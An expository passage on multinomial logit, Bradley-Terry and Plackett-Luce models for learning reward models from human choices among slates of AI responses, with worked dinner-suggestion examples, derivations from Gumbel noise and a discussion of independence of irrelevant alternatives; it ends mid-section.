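# Multinomial Logit Models of Choice from a Slate of Responses in Learning from Human Preferences

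## Learning from human comparisons, and what a slate is

Developers of AI assistants want their models to give helpful, accurate and courteous answers, but nobody has managed to write those qualities as a formula that a computer could maximise. In learning from human preferences, people instead compare several answers to the same request and indicate which they prefer. A statistical procedure turns their judgements into a numerical reward, which further training tries to raise. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

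A slate is the set of responses that a person sees together, and K is the number of responses in it. When the person picks the best one, the multinomial logit model takes the probability of choosing a response to be proportional to the exponential of its hidden reward. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most preference training. How far a developer can rely on the model depends on three questions. The first is what the model assumes about the people who choose. The second is what the developer can learn about the rewards from their choices if those assumptions hold, and how many choices that takes. The third is what the developer gains by showing four or eight responses instead of two.

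### The training pipeline

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. After its initial training on a large body of documents, it tends to continue a question as if the text were a web page. Developers therefore train it on example requests paired with good answers until it replies like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this training on examples as the first of three steps, followed by preference collection and reinforcement learning.

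The second step starts from a collection of prompts, which are requests that users might type. For each prompt, the model generates two or more responses, which usually differ because generation involves random sampling, and a person says which is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a draft of a polite apology with a new date. The other advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it.

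Developers fit a reward model to many such judgements. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training adjusts the model so that the responses people chose get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. It can then score far more new text than people could read.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage researchers call the language model a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is a whole response.

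The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited sample of text. A policy that chases its scores far enough will end up producing text unlike anything people judged, where the scores mean little. So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

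Here π is the policy under training and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

This trade-off has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives only two responses, each half the time, and one has a reward higher by 1. The trained policy then gives the better response about 73% of the time with β = 1, about 98% with β = 0.25, and about 56% with β = 4. A response with zero probability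 under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early OpenAI experiment that ran the whole pipeline with slates of four. The researchers had GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, continue excerpts from books. Paid labelers picked the best of four continuations, judging by positive sentiment in one task and by vivid description in another. People preferred the text of a model retrained on about 5,000 picks to the original model's text 86% of the time. The labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

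After 60,000 labels, their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labelers may also have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. From these comparisons, the reward model could learn only what people chose under those conditions.

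Preference training is now one component among several. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that also use large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI judges now often replace human labelers. The statistical problem is unchanged, because a human or machine chooser still evaluates a slate and reports something about it.

### What a person can report about a slate

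The word "slate" comes from work on consumer choice and recommendation. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) defines it as any non-empty subset of the available items, and gives the films on a Netflix screen as an example. For a language model, the available items are all the responses it could give to one prompt, and the slate is the handful that a person sees. According to Lambert, image-generation companies like Midjourney show users a slate of several images for each request and train on which one the user selects.

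Take an invented prompt: "Suggest a cheap dinner for six, one of whom is vegetarian." The model produces four responses.

- A: a bean chilli, with quantities and a rough cost.
- B: a lentil soup, described in one line.
- C: a roast chicken, with the advice that the vegetarian can eat the side dishes.
- D: some remarks on the price of groceries, and no dish.

Suppose a person ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst and considers only A and B acceptable. How much of this opinion the training data captures depends on what the person is asked. Four responses form six pairs, so a simple measure is how many of those pairs the person's answer puts in order.

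| Form of feedback | What the person reports | Pairs settled | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | A | 3 of 6 | The order of B, C and D |
| Top-m ranking, with m = 2 | A, then B | 5 of 6 | The order of C and D |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | How large the gaps are, and whether any response is good |
| Set of acceptable responses | A and B | 4 of 6 | Whether A beats B, and whether C beats D |

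A single choice also doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. Someone shown four useless responses still has to name one, and Lambert points out that the chosen response in preference data is often just the better of those offered, with no guarantee that it is correct. A ranking doesn't show this either, but the acceptable set does, because it records that the person would have served A or B and rejected the rest. (Its four pairs in the table assume, reasonably, that the person likes every accepted response better than every rejected one.) The most similar format in common use is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply, and Raheja and Pochhi describe a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that needs only such good-or-bad labels. Neither a button press nor an acceptable set is a choice of the best response, so a model of choice can use them only with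 an added assumption about how good a response must be for people to accept it.

Single choices and full rankings are easy to confuse because they are equivalent in a slate of two, where naming the better response also ranks the slate. They differ from K = 3 onward. At K = 4, a person can give 4 different answers to "which is best?" and 24 to "put these in order". Results about one kind of feedback need not carry over to the other. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats both, along with the top-m ranking between them, as cases of a general "ranked choice", in which the person orders the best few responses and leaves the others unordered.

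Some interfaces also let the labeler declare a tie or call the responses incomparable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers commonly treat a tie as if each response had an equal chance of winning, and drop the incomparable cases from the data.

### Likelihood, with a coin

Rewards can be estimated from picks using maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the chance of that exact sequence of tosses is p⁷(1 − p)³. This is called the likelihood of p, given the tosses. It is about 0.0010 for p = 0.5 (a fair coin), 0.0022 for p = 0.7, and 0.0005 for p = 0.9. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the value of p that makes the likelihood largest, which here is 0.7, the observed share of heads.

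The likelihood is the probability of the data under a guess about the coin, not the probability that the guess is right. Ten tosses leave plenty of room for error, since p = 0.7 makes them only 2.3 times as probable as a fair coin does. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio exceeds 10³⁵. In practice people maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same p and turns a long product into a sum.

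A slate of two can be treated like the coin. Suppose ten people compare the bean chilli with the lentil soup, and seven choose the chilli. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of choosing the chilli is 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means the chilli's reward is about 0.85 higher than the soup's.

Real datasets usually contain thousands of different pairs, each judged once, rather than ten opinions on the same pair. Estimation is still possible because the reward model computes every reward from the same parameters, so training on a choice between two dinner suggestions also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts. Training searches for the parameter values that give all the recorded choices together the highest probability.

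If all ten people choose the chilli, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap widens, so no finite gap maximizes it. A large network can also overfit a small dataset in other ways. To limit overfitting, Ziegler and colleagues trained on their labels for only one pass, which Lambert calls the most common practice.

### Why comparisons, and why two at a time

When people score each response out of ten, one labeler's seven can be another's five, and the same labeler may grow harsher over an afternoon. Comparisons remove much of this inconsistency because labelers judge the responses on a slate against each other. Ziegler and colleagues tried a similar scoring method in early experiments and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Kaufmann and colleagues also credit comparisons with less bias and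 inconsistency than ratings. Both rating and comparing responses are easier than writing a good one.

Comparisons are still noisy. When the OpenAI researchers judged slates of four responses on sentiment and on one of the summarisation tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. They agreed with the paid labelers on 38% of the sentiment slates and 46% of the summarisation slates. A rule that the response with the highest reward always wins would contradict these data, so the models in this field give each response a probability of winning.

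A comparison also carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding by Tien and colleagues that reward models trained on pairs are prone to rely on irrelevant features of the text, partly because each label contains so little information.

Pairs are popular even though they give the least informative comparison. OpenAI had used slates of four in 2019, but its next project of this kind, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), collected judgements between two summaries. Kaufmann and colleagues note that ordering many items is more mentally demanding than comparing two, which is one argument for pairs. Another is that pairs are convenient for training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers reduce richer judgements to one chosen and one rejected response because data in that form are easy to optimise on.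 It also lists the idea that pairwise preferences are an adequate basis for human values as one of the field's presumptions, and this classification seems right.

A dataset of pairs may have been made from larger slates. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked whole slates, and the developers then split the rankings into pairs. Tang and Feng report that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest and the lowest. They argue that reducing slates to pairs risks distorting the original preferences and losing useful information.

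Larger slates can also save reading time per comparison, because a labeler reads the prompt only once per slate. With a 1,000-word article and 100-word summaries, a slate of two takes 1,200 words of reading and a slate of four takes 1,400. The labeler reads a sixth more, and a single choice settles three pairs instead of one. The saving shrinks when the prompt is one line long and the responses fill a page. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Askell and colleagues in which ranking worked better than binary comparison, so labelers are probably shown two responses more out of convenience than because of evidence that two is the best number.

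## The multinomial logit rule for choosing one response

The multinomial logit model (MNL) uses the same formula for a slate of two responses as for a slate of eight. Let r₁ to r_K be the hidden rewards of the K responses to one prompt. The probability that the person picks response i is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(r_j)}$$

The exponential turns every reward, even a negative one, into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.72. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax.

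Suppose the four dinner suggestions from the previous section have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Their weights sum to 5.735.

| Response | Reward | Weight, exp(reward) | Probability of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bean chilli, with quantities and cost | 1 | 2.718 | 47% |
| B: lentil soup, in one line | 0.5 | 1.649 | 29% |
| C: roast chicken | 0 | 1.000 | 17% |
| D: remarks on prices, no dish | −1 | 0.368 | 6% |

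The chilli is the most likely pick, but the person picks something else more than half the time. Two people who chose independently with these probabilities would pick the same response 34% of the time. That is close to the 38% agreement that Ziegler and colleagues found between themselves and their paid labelers on sentiment slates.

Now take the chicken and the remarks on prices off the slate. The chilli's probability becomes 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.649), or 62%. With two responses the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and dividing its top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives the form in which most papers write it:

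$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}$$

The ratio of two responses' choice probabilities depends only on the gap between their rewards. The chilli's reward is 0.5 higher than the soup's, so the chilli is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen, whether the slate has four responses or two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it is the model's most disputed property.

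*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) sets up preference training in the general form, where a slate has two or more responses and each observation consists of a prompt, a slate and the position of the preferred response. Work on recommender systems uses the same rule to model what people click. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adds a "null item" to every slate to represent a user who picks nothing. If the dinner slate had a null item with a reward of 0, the person would turn down all four suggestions about 15% of the time.

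### Deriving the rule from noisy rewards

Many formulas could turn rewards into probabilities, so using the exponential needs justification. The usual justification is the random utility model, in which the person perceives each response's reward with a new random error on each occasion and picks the response with the largest sum of reward and error. Suppose the errors are −0.3 for the chilli, 1.1 for the soup, 0.4 for the chicken and 0.2 for the remarks on prices. The sums are then 0.7, 1.6, 0.4 and −0.8, and the person picks the soup.

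The choice probabilities follow the MNL formula if each error is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). This distribution peaks at 0 and has a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.28. Its right tail is longer than its left, so large overestimates of a response are more common than large underestimates.

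To derive the formula, we first fix the total for response i at some value u. Response i is chosen if every other total is below u. For another response j, this requires an error below u − r_j, which has probability exp(−e^(−(u − r_j))). The errors are independent, so the probability that i is chosen is the product of these probabilities. For example, if the chilli's total is 2, the soup's total is below 2 with probability 80%, the chicken's with probability 87% and the remarks' with probability 95%, so the chilli is chosen with probability 66%.

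The total for response i can take any value, so the next step is to average over all of them, weighting each u by its probability density. The density is the derivative of the Gumbel probability, evaluated at u − r_i. This gives

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \underbrace{e^{-(u-r_i)}\exp\left(-e^{-(u-r_i)}\right)}_{\text{density of } i\text{'s total at } u}\;\prod_{j\neq i}\underbrace{\exp\left(-e^{-(u-r_j)}\right)}_{j\text{ falls below } u}\,du$$

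The density contains a factor of exactly the kind that each rival contributes. Put it in with the others, and the product runs over all K responses. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and e^(−(u − r_j)) equals e^(−u) times exp(r_j). With S for the sum of all K weights, the integral becomes

$$P(i)=e^{r_i}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u}\exp\left(-S e^{-u}\right)du$$

Now substitute t = e^(−u). As u runs from minus infinity to infinity, t falls from infinity to 0, and e^(−u) du becomes −dt. Reversing the limits removes the minus sign:

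$$P(i)=e^{r_i}\int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-St}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_i}}{S}$$

This is the MNL formula. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000) explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* that a similar integral gives the choice probabilities for any joint distribution of the errors. For most distributions, however, the integral does not reduce to such a simple formula.

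Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* uses a shorter argument that avoids the integral. The largest of several independent Gumbel totals is itself a Gumbel variable, centred on the logarithm of the sum of their weights. The chilli's three rivals can therefore be replaced with a single rival whose reward is log(1.649 + 1 + 0.368), or 1.10. This is 0.10 higher than the chilli's reward, even though each of the three has a lower reward than the chilli. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and a gap of −0.10 gives the chilli a 47% chance of being chosen.

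The errors can be interpreted in two ways. According to the Academy, psychologists treated a person's choices as random in themselves, while the economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know about that person. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that the two accounts are formally equivalent when each person makes one choice. In preference data, however, the interpretation changes what the rewards mean. They describe a judgement that the labelers share if the noise comes from inattention, but if it comes from differences in taste, they describe a typical labeler, and it's possible that no actual labeler agrees with them.

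Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their slates to five different labelers each to measure how often labelers agree. These repeats can't separate inattention from differences in taste, because both produce disagreement. To separate them, a developer would have to show the same slate to the same labeler twice.

### A ranking as a chain of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends the MNL rule to ranking feedback. The person picks the best response on the slate, then the best of those that remain, and carries on until one is left. Each step is an MNL choice from a smaller slate. Writing σ(1) for the response in first place, σ(2) for the one in second and so on, the probability of a ranking is

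$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(r_{\sigma(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(r_{\sigma(j)})}$$

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the chilli wins the slate of four with probability 0.474. The soup then beats the chicken and the remarks with probability 1.649 / 3.017, or 0.547, and the chicken beats the remarks with probability 1 / 1.368, or 0.731. The last factor is always 1, so the product is 0.189, and the person gives this ranking about 19% of the time. It is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings, each of which would have a 4% chance if the rewards were equal. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability of less than half a percent.

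Drawing one Gumbel error for each response and sorting the totals gives each ranking the same probability as the chain does, so the chain doesn't need fresh noise at each step. The errors in the earlier example rank the soup first, then the chilli, the chicken and the remarks. This ranking has a 14% probability.

The probability of a ranking depends on whether the labeler picks the best response first or eliminates the worst first. If the labeler repeatedly eliminates the worst remaining response, with probabilities proportional to exp(−r), the ranking A, B, C, D occurs 18.3% of the time instead of 18.9%. The difference is tiny for this slate, but it means that the Plackett-Luce model makes an assumption about how people construct a ranking as well as about how they choose.

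The terminology in this literature can be confusing. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the MNL formula for the top response under the name Plackett-Luce. This is reasonable, since the Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from successive MNL choices, and the top response is the first of these. But the paper's "K-wise comparison" is a full ranking of the slate, while Kang's slate of K yields a single choice, so two papers with the same K may describe quite different amounts of data.

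### The loss for one observed choice

To fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, developers minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. If the person picked response i, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log P(i) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(r_j)\;-\;r_i$$

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with this loss on slates of four, though they print it without the minus sign it needs to be minimised. With the dinner rewards, the loss is 0.75 if the person picks the chilli and 2.75 if the person picks the remarks on prices. If all four rewards were equal, the loss would be log 4, or 1.39, whichever response the person picked.

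Computing the formula as written can fail when rewards are large. The exponential of 1,000, for example, is too large for a computer's ordinary number format. The standard fix is to subtract the largest reward from every reward first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) uses this trick for a related model.

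Training reduces the loss using its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each reward. The derivative of the log-sum term with respect to r_j is exp(r_j) divided by the sum of the weights, which is the choice probability p_j. The second term contributes −1 for the chosen response and 0 for the others. So if the person picks the soup, a small training step raises the soup's reward in proportion to 1 − 0.287, or 0.713. It lowers the other rewards in proportion to their probabilities, which are 0.474 for the chilli, 0.174 for the chicken and 0.064 for the remarks. The changes sum to zero, and most of the decrease falls on the chilli, the most probable of the unchosen responses.

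In practice, training adjusts the reward model's shared parameters, not each reward separately. In the simplest case the reward is linear, r_j = θ·φ_j, where φ_j is a list of numerical features of response j and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. By the chain rule, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\phi_i-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,\phi_j$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood for one choice is the chosen response's features minus the average features of all responses in the slate, weighted by the model's choice probabilities. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) writes each option's contribution as (observed choice minus probability) times features, where the observed choice is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Summing these contributions over the options gives the same gradient.

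Three yes-or-no features are enough to produce the dinner rewards. A response gains 0.5 if the vegetarian can eat the main dish, another 0.5 if it gives quantities and a cost, and loses 1 if it names no dish.

| Feature | Current weight | Value for the soup | Value the model expected | Push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the vegetarian | 0.5 | 1 | 0.761 | +0.239 |
| Gives quantities and a cost | 0.5 | 0 | 0.474 | −0.474 |
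| Names no dish | −1 | 0 | 0.064 | −0.064 |

The largest push is against quantities and costs, because the person passed over the only response that had them. The push towards vegetarian food is smaller because the model already gave a vegetarian pick a 75% chance. If the model's expected features, averaged over the whole dataset, match the average features of the chosen responses, the pushes cancel and training has reached a minimum.

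The second derivative shows that there are no misleading minima to get stuck in. When θ changes, each probability p_j changes at the rate p_j(φ_j − φ̄), where φ̄ stands for the expected features. Differentiating the gradient of the loss therefore gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,(\phi_j-\bar\phi)(\phi_j-\bar\phi)^{\top}$$

This is the covariance matrix of the features under the model's choice probabilities. Along any direction v in the space of weights, the curvature of the loss is the variance of v·φ_j, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and any minimum is global. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a close relative of the MNL model without computing the matrix. Its argument is that the log-sum-exp function is convex, that it stays convex when its inputs are linear in the parameters,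 and that subtracting a linear term preserves convexity.

McFadden pointed out that the second derivative does not depend on which response the person picked. The curvature depends only on the slate and the current weights, so it equals the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation determines the parameters. *Online Assortment and Price Optimization Under Contextual Choice Models* (2025) uses this equality. In the dinner example, the curvature is 0.249 for the weight on quantities and costs but only 0.060 for the weight on naming no dish, because the model already assigns a probability close to 1 to the person picking a dish.

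The best weights are unique if the log-likelihood is strictly concave. McFadden describes it that way, but strict concavity requires the features to vary enough within slates. If every response in the dataset named a dish, the third weight would not affect any choice, and the loss would be flat in that direction.

Convexity also depends on the reward being linear in the parameters, and a language model's reward isn't linear in most of them. Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed, which amounts to training only the network's last layer, and they acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers could train the features too. For a full network, the loss is still convex in the rewards but not in the parameters, so training isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. With linear rewards, the Plackett-Luce loss for rankings is also convex, because it is the sum of the convex losses for each choice in the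 chain.

### The scale of the noise

The formula so far takes the noise to have a standard deviation of 1.28. To make choosers more or less consistent, one divides every reward by a temperature T:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j/T)}$$

Dividing the rewards by T is the same as multiplying the Gumbel noise by T. Zhu and colleagues mention a temperature that divides the rewards and set it to 1. The Academy, Bierlaire, and Ie and colleagues instead multiply the rewards by a factor, so a large value means little noise.

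For the dinner slate, temperature has the following effect. The last column gives the chance that two people who choose independently will agree.

| Temperature | Noise (standard deviation) | A | B | C | D | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 47% | 29% | 17% | 6% | 34% |
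| 2 | 2.57 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 13% | 28% |
| 10 | 12.8 | 27% | 26% | 25% | 22% | 25% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the noise is small compared with the gap of 0.5 between the chilli and the soup, so it hardly ever changes which total is largest. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the best response approaches 100%, split equally if several responses tie for best, and the model becomes the textbook economic model of a person who always takes the best option. At a temperature of 10, the noise is much larger than the largest gap on the slate, which is 2, and the choice is close to picking one of the four responses uniformly at random.

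The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices. This rate would correspond to a temperature a little below 0.4 if all their slates had rewards like these. But slates vary, and a single model's outputs are often close in quality, so low agreement may reflect small differences in quality as well as noisy labelers.

Doubling all the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so only the ratio of reward to temperature affects choices. Setting T to 1 fixes the unit of reward so that a response with a reward 1 higher than another's is chosen in 73% of comparisons between the two. The unit matters when a developer trains a policy on the rewards, because they are weighed against the penalty β for leaving the reference policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward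 model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs, to keep its scale consistent across training. After such a rescaling, a gap of 1 may no longer correspond to a 73% win rate.

Zeng and colleagues describe a second route to the choice formula, without Gumbel noise, that explains why β resembles a temperature. A person sets a probability for each option to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from some default behaviour. The divergence may represent the effort of processing information. If the default gives all options equal probability, the solution is the MNL formula with temperature β. If the default is a language model's reference policy, the solution is the trained policy described in the previous section.

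### From Gaussian noise to preference training

The oldest version of this idea used normal (Gaussian) noise instead. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare two stimuli by drawing a normally distributed score for each and choosing the one with the higher score. In this model, called the probit model, the probability of choosing the first is Φ((r₁ − r₂)/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores.

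For pairs, probit and Bradley-Terry are hard to tell apart except at large gaps. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation as the Gumbel noise, the chilli beats the soup 61% of the time instead of 62%. But when one response is better by 6, the worse one wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 2,100 under probit. A careless click on such a pair pushes the gap down about twice as hard in a probit fit, and the push keeps growing as the gap widens, whereas under Bradley-Terry it never exceeds 1. This is a modest reason to prefer the logistic form for crowdsourced labels.

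On larger slates, the practical difference is that probit is harder to compute. Its main attraction is that Gaussian errors can be correlated, so that two similar responses are misjudged together. But the choice probabilities then have no convenient formula. In 1976 McFadden reported that evaluating them numerically was easy for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Simulation methods from the 1980s, some of them McFadden's, made the calculation easier, but they did not give probit a formula as simple as the softmax.

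The multinomial logit rule grew out of the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 as a way to score tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced the model again in 1952 for paired comparisons, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to choices from any number of options. Luce derived the rule from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, without assuming any noise.

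Train (2012), in *Logit*, credits three people with connecting Luce's formula to random utility. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that the formula is consistent with people maximising utility. Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel noise produces it, a proof that Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that the formula implies Gumbel noise. (McFadden's 1976 survey calls the distribution "Weibull", a name that statisticians now give to a different one.) Because of the converse, anyone who applies the formula to slates and interprets it as independent, identically distributed errors is assuming that the errors are Gumbel, whether or not labelers' errors are. Train attributes the model's popularity to its closed formula and ease of interpretation.

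Phoebe Cottingham's study of how highway planners select routes prompted much of McFadden's work on the model, and by 1965 he had written a program to fit it by maximum likelihood. Economists later used the model to study choices of transport, housing and telephone service. The Plackett-Luce ranking model is named partly after the statistician Robin Plackett, who published an analysis of permutations in 1975.

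In preference training, the prompt corresponds to the traveller's circumstances, and the responses correspond to the car, the bus and the train. Early work in 2017 used the pairwise form, and larger slates soon followed. Thousands of commuters in a city choose among the same few ways to get to work, but a language model generates new responses for almost every slate.

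## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The constant odds known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follow directly from the multinomial logit formula. Divide the probability of picking response i by the probability of picking response j, and the sum of the weights cancels:

$$\frac{P(i\mid S)}{P(j\mid S)}=\frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_j)}=\exp(r_i-r_j)$$

S stands for any slate that contains both responses.

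When someone picks one of two given responses from a larger slate, the probability of each therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model. On the slate of four dinner suggestions, the person picks either the chilli or the soup 76% of the time, and 62% of those picks are the chilli. The chilli is also picked 62% of the time when only those two are offered. If real people choose this way, a developer can pool data from slates of different sizes, and adding a response to a slate doesn't distort what the data imply about the others. Otherwise, the fitted reward of a response depends partly on which responses appeared with it.

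### Luce's axiom and its converse

Luce stated the property as a rule about choosing in stages. In the notation of *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), for any smaller slate B inside a slate A, and any option a in B,

$$p(a,A)=p(a,B)\,p(B,A)$$

The probability of picking a from the whole slate equals the probability that the pick is in B times the probability of picking a when only B is on offer. For the chilli this is 0.76 × 0.62 = 0.47, the same as before. The axiom is equivalent to constant odds.

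More importantly, the converse also holds. If the axiom holds and no choice probability is zero, then there are rewards for which the MNL formula gives every choice probability. The proof gives each response a weight equal to its choice probability on the slate of all responses. By the axiom, the odds between any two responses are the same on every slate that contains both, so the probabilities on any smaller slate have the same ratios as the weights. Since those probabilities sum to one, each equals the response's weight divided by the sum of the weights on that slate. The rewards are the logarithms of the weights, and they are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them.

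So anyone who uses the softmax formula with one fixed reward per response assumes IIA.

The axiom also restricts choices from slates of two, because it makes odds multiply. If the chilli beats the soup with odds of 1.65 to 1 and the soup beats the chicken with the same odds, the chilli must beat the chicken with odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73% of the time. Researchers can test that rule with a dataset of pairs, but they can't use it to learn how adding a third response to the slate affects the odds between the first two.

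### Three options identify the noise

McFadden's converse, that the MNL formula implies Gumbel noise, holds only if the slates are large enough. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that when the errors are independent and identically distributed, it holds once the experiment includes slates of three. With only pairs, other distributions produce exactly the same choice probabilities as Gumbel noise.

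The reason is that a choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their errors. Bradley-Terry requires this difference to follow the logistic distribution, and Gumbel errors are one way to get it. Yellott points to another, constructed by the mathematician R. G. Laha, whose formula fills at least a page. Nobody would choose it as a theory of behaviour, but no amount of pairwise data could rule it out. (Normal noise is an exception. If the differences are normal, the errors must be normal as well.)

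The proof uses the characteristic function of an error X, c(t), which is the average of e^(itX) and completely determines the distribution of X. The difference of two independent errors with this distribution has the characteristic function c(t)c(−t), which is the squared size of the complex number c(t). This product doesn't depend on the angle of c(t), so error distributions whose characteristic functions differ only in angle give the same choice probabilities for pairs.

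A choice from three responses depends on two differences jointly, and their characteristic function is c(s)c(t)c(−s−t). Suppose a second distribution, with characteristic function g, gives the same choices on the same scale. Then the ratio h = g/c satisfies

$$h(s)\,h(t)=h(s+t)$$

The only solution that characteristic functions allow is h(t) = e^(ibt), which amounts to adding a constant b to every error. This never changes a choice, so the two distributions are equivalent as models of choice. The argument divides by c, so c must never be zero, which is true for the Gumbel distribution. Yellott conjectured that three options would identify every noise distribution, but gave a counterexample in a later note. The counterexample does not affect the Gumbel result.

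In preference training, a perfect fit to pairwise choices is no evidence about choices from larger slates, because two theories can give the same choice probabilities for every pair and different ones once a third response is added.

Yellott also derived the axiom from a more intuitive premise. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered k identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee shouldn't change. Among independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors guarantee this for every k. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single Gumbel error shifted up by log k, and all three drinks gain the same shift. If the errors are bounded, the probability of choosing the drink with the highest reward approaches 1 as k grows.

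The premise requires the same number of copies of every drink. If only the coffee is copied, the Gumbel model shifts only coffee's utility.

### Near-copies on the slate

Suppose responses A and B are equally good, so each is chosen half the time when they are the only two options. If we add A′, a copy of A with one or two words replaced by synonyms, all three responses have the same reward, and the model predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time. But a person who can't tell A from A′ is still choosing between two things, so they will choose B half the time and A and A′ a quarter of the time each. Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

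Fit the model to many such choices. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the observed shares, so B needs twice the weight of A:

$$r_B-r_A=\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

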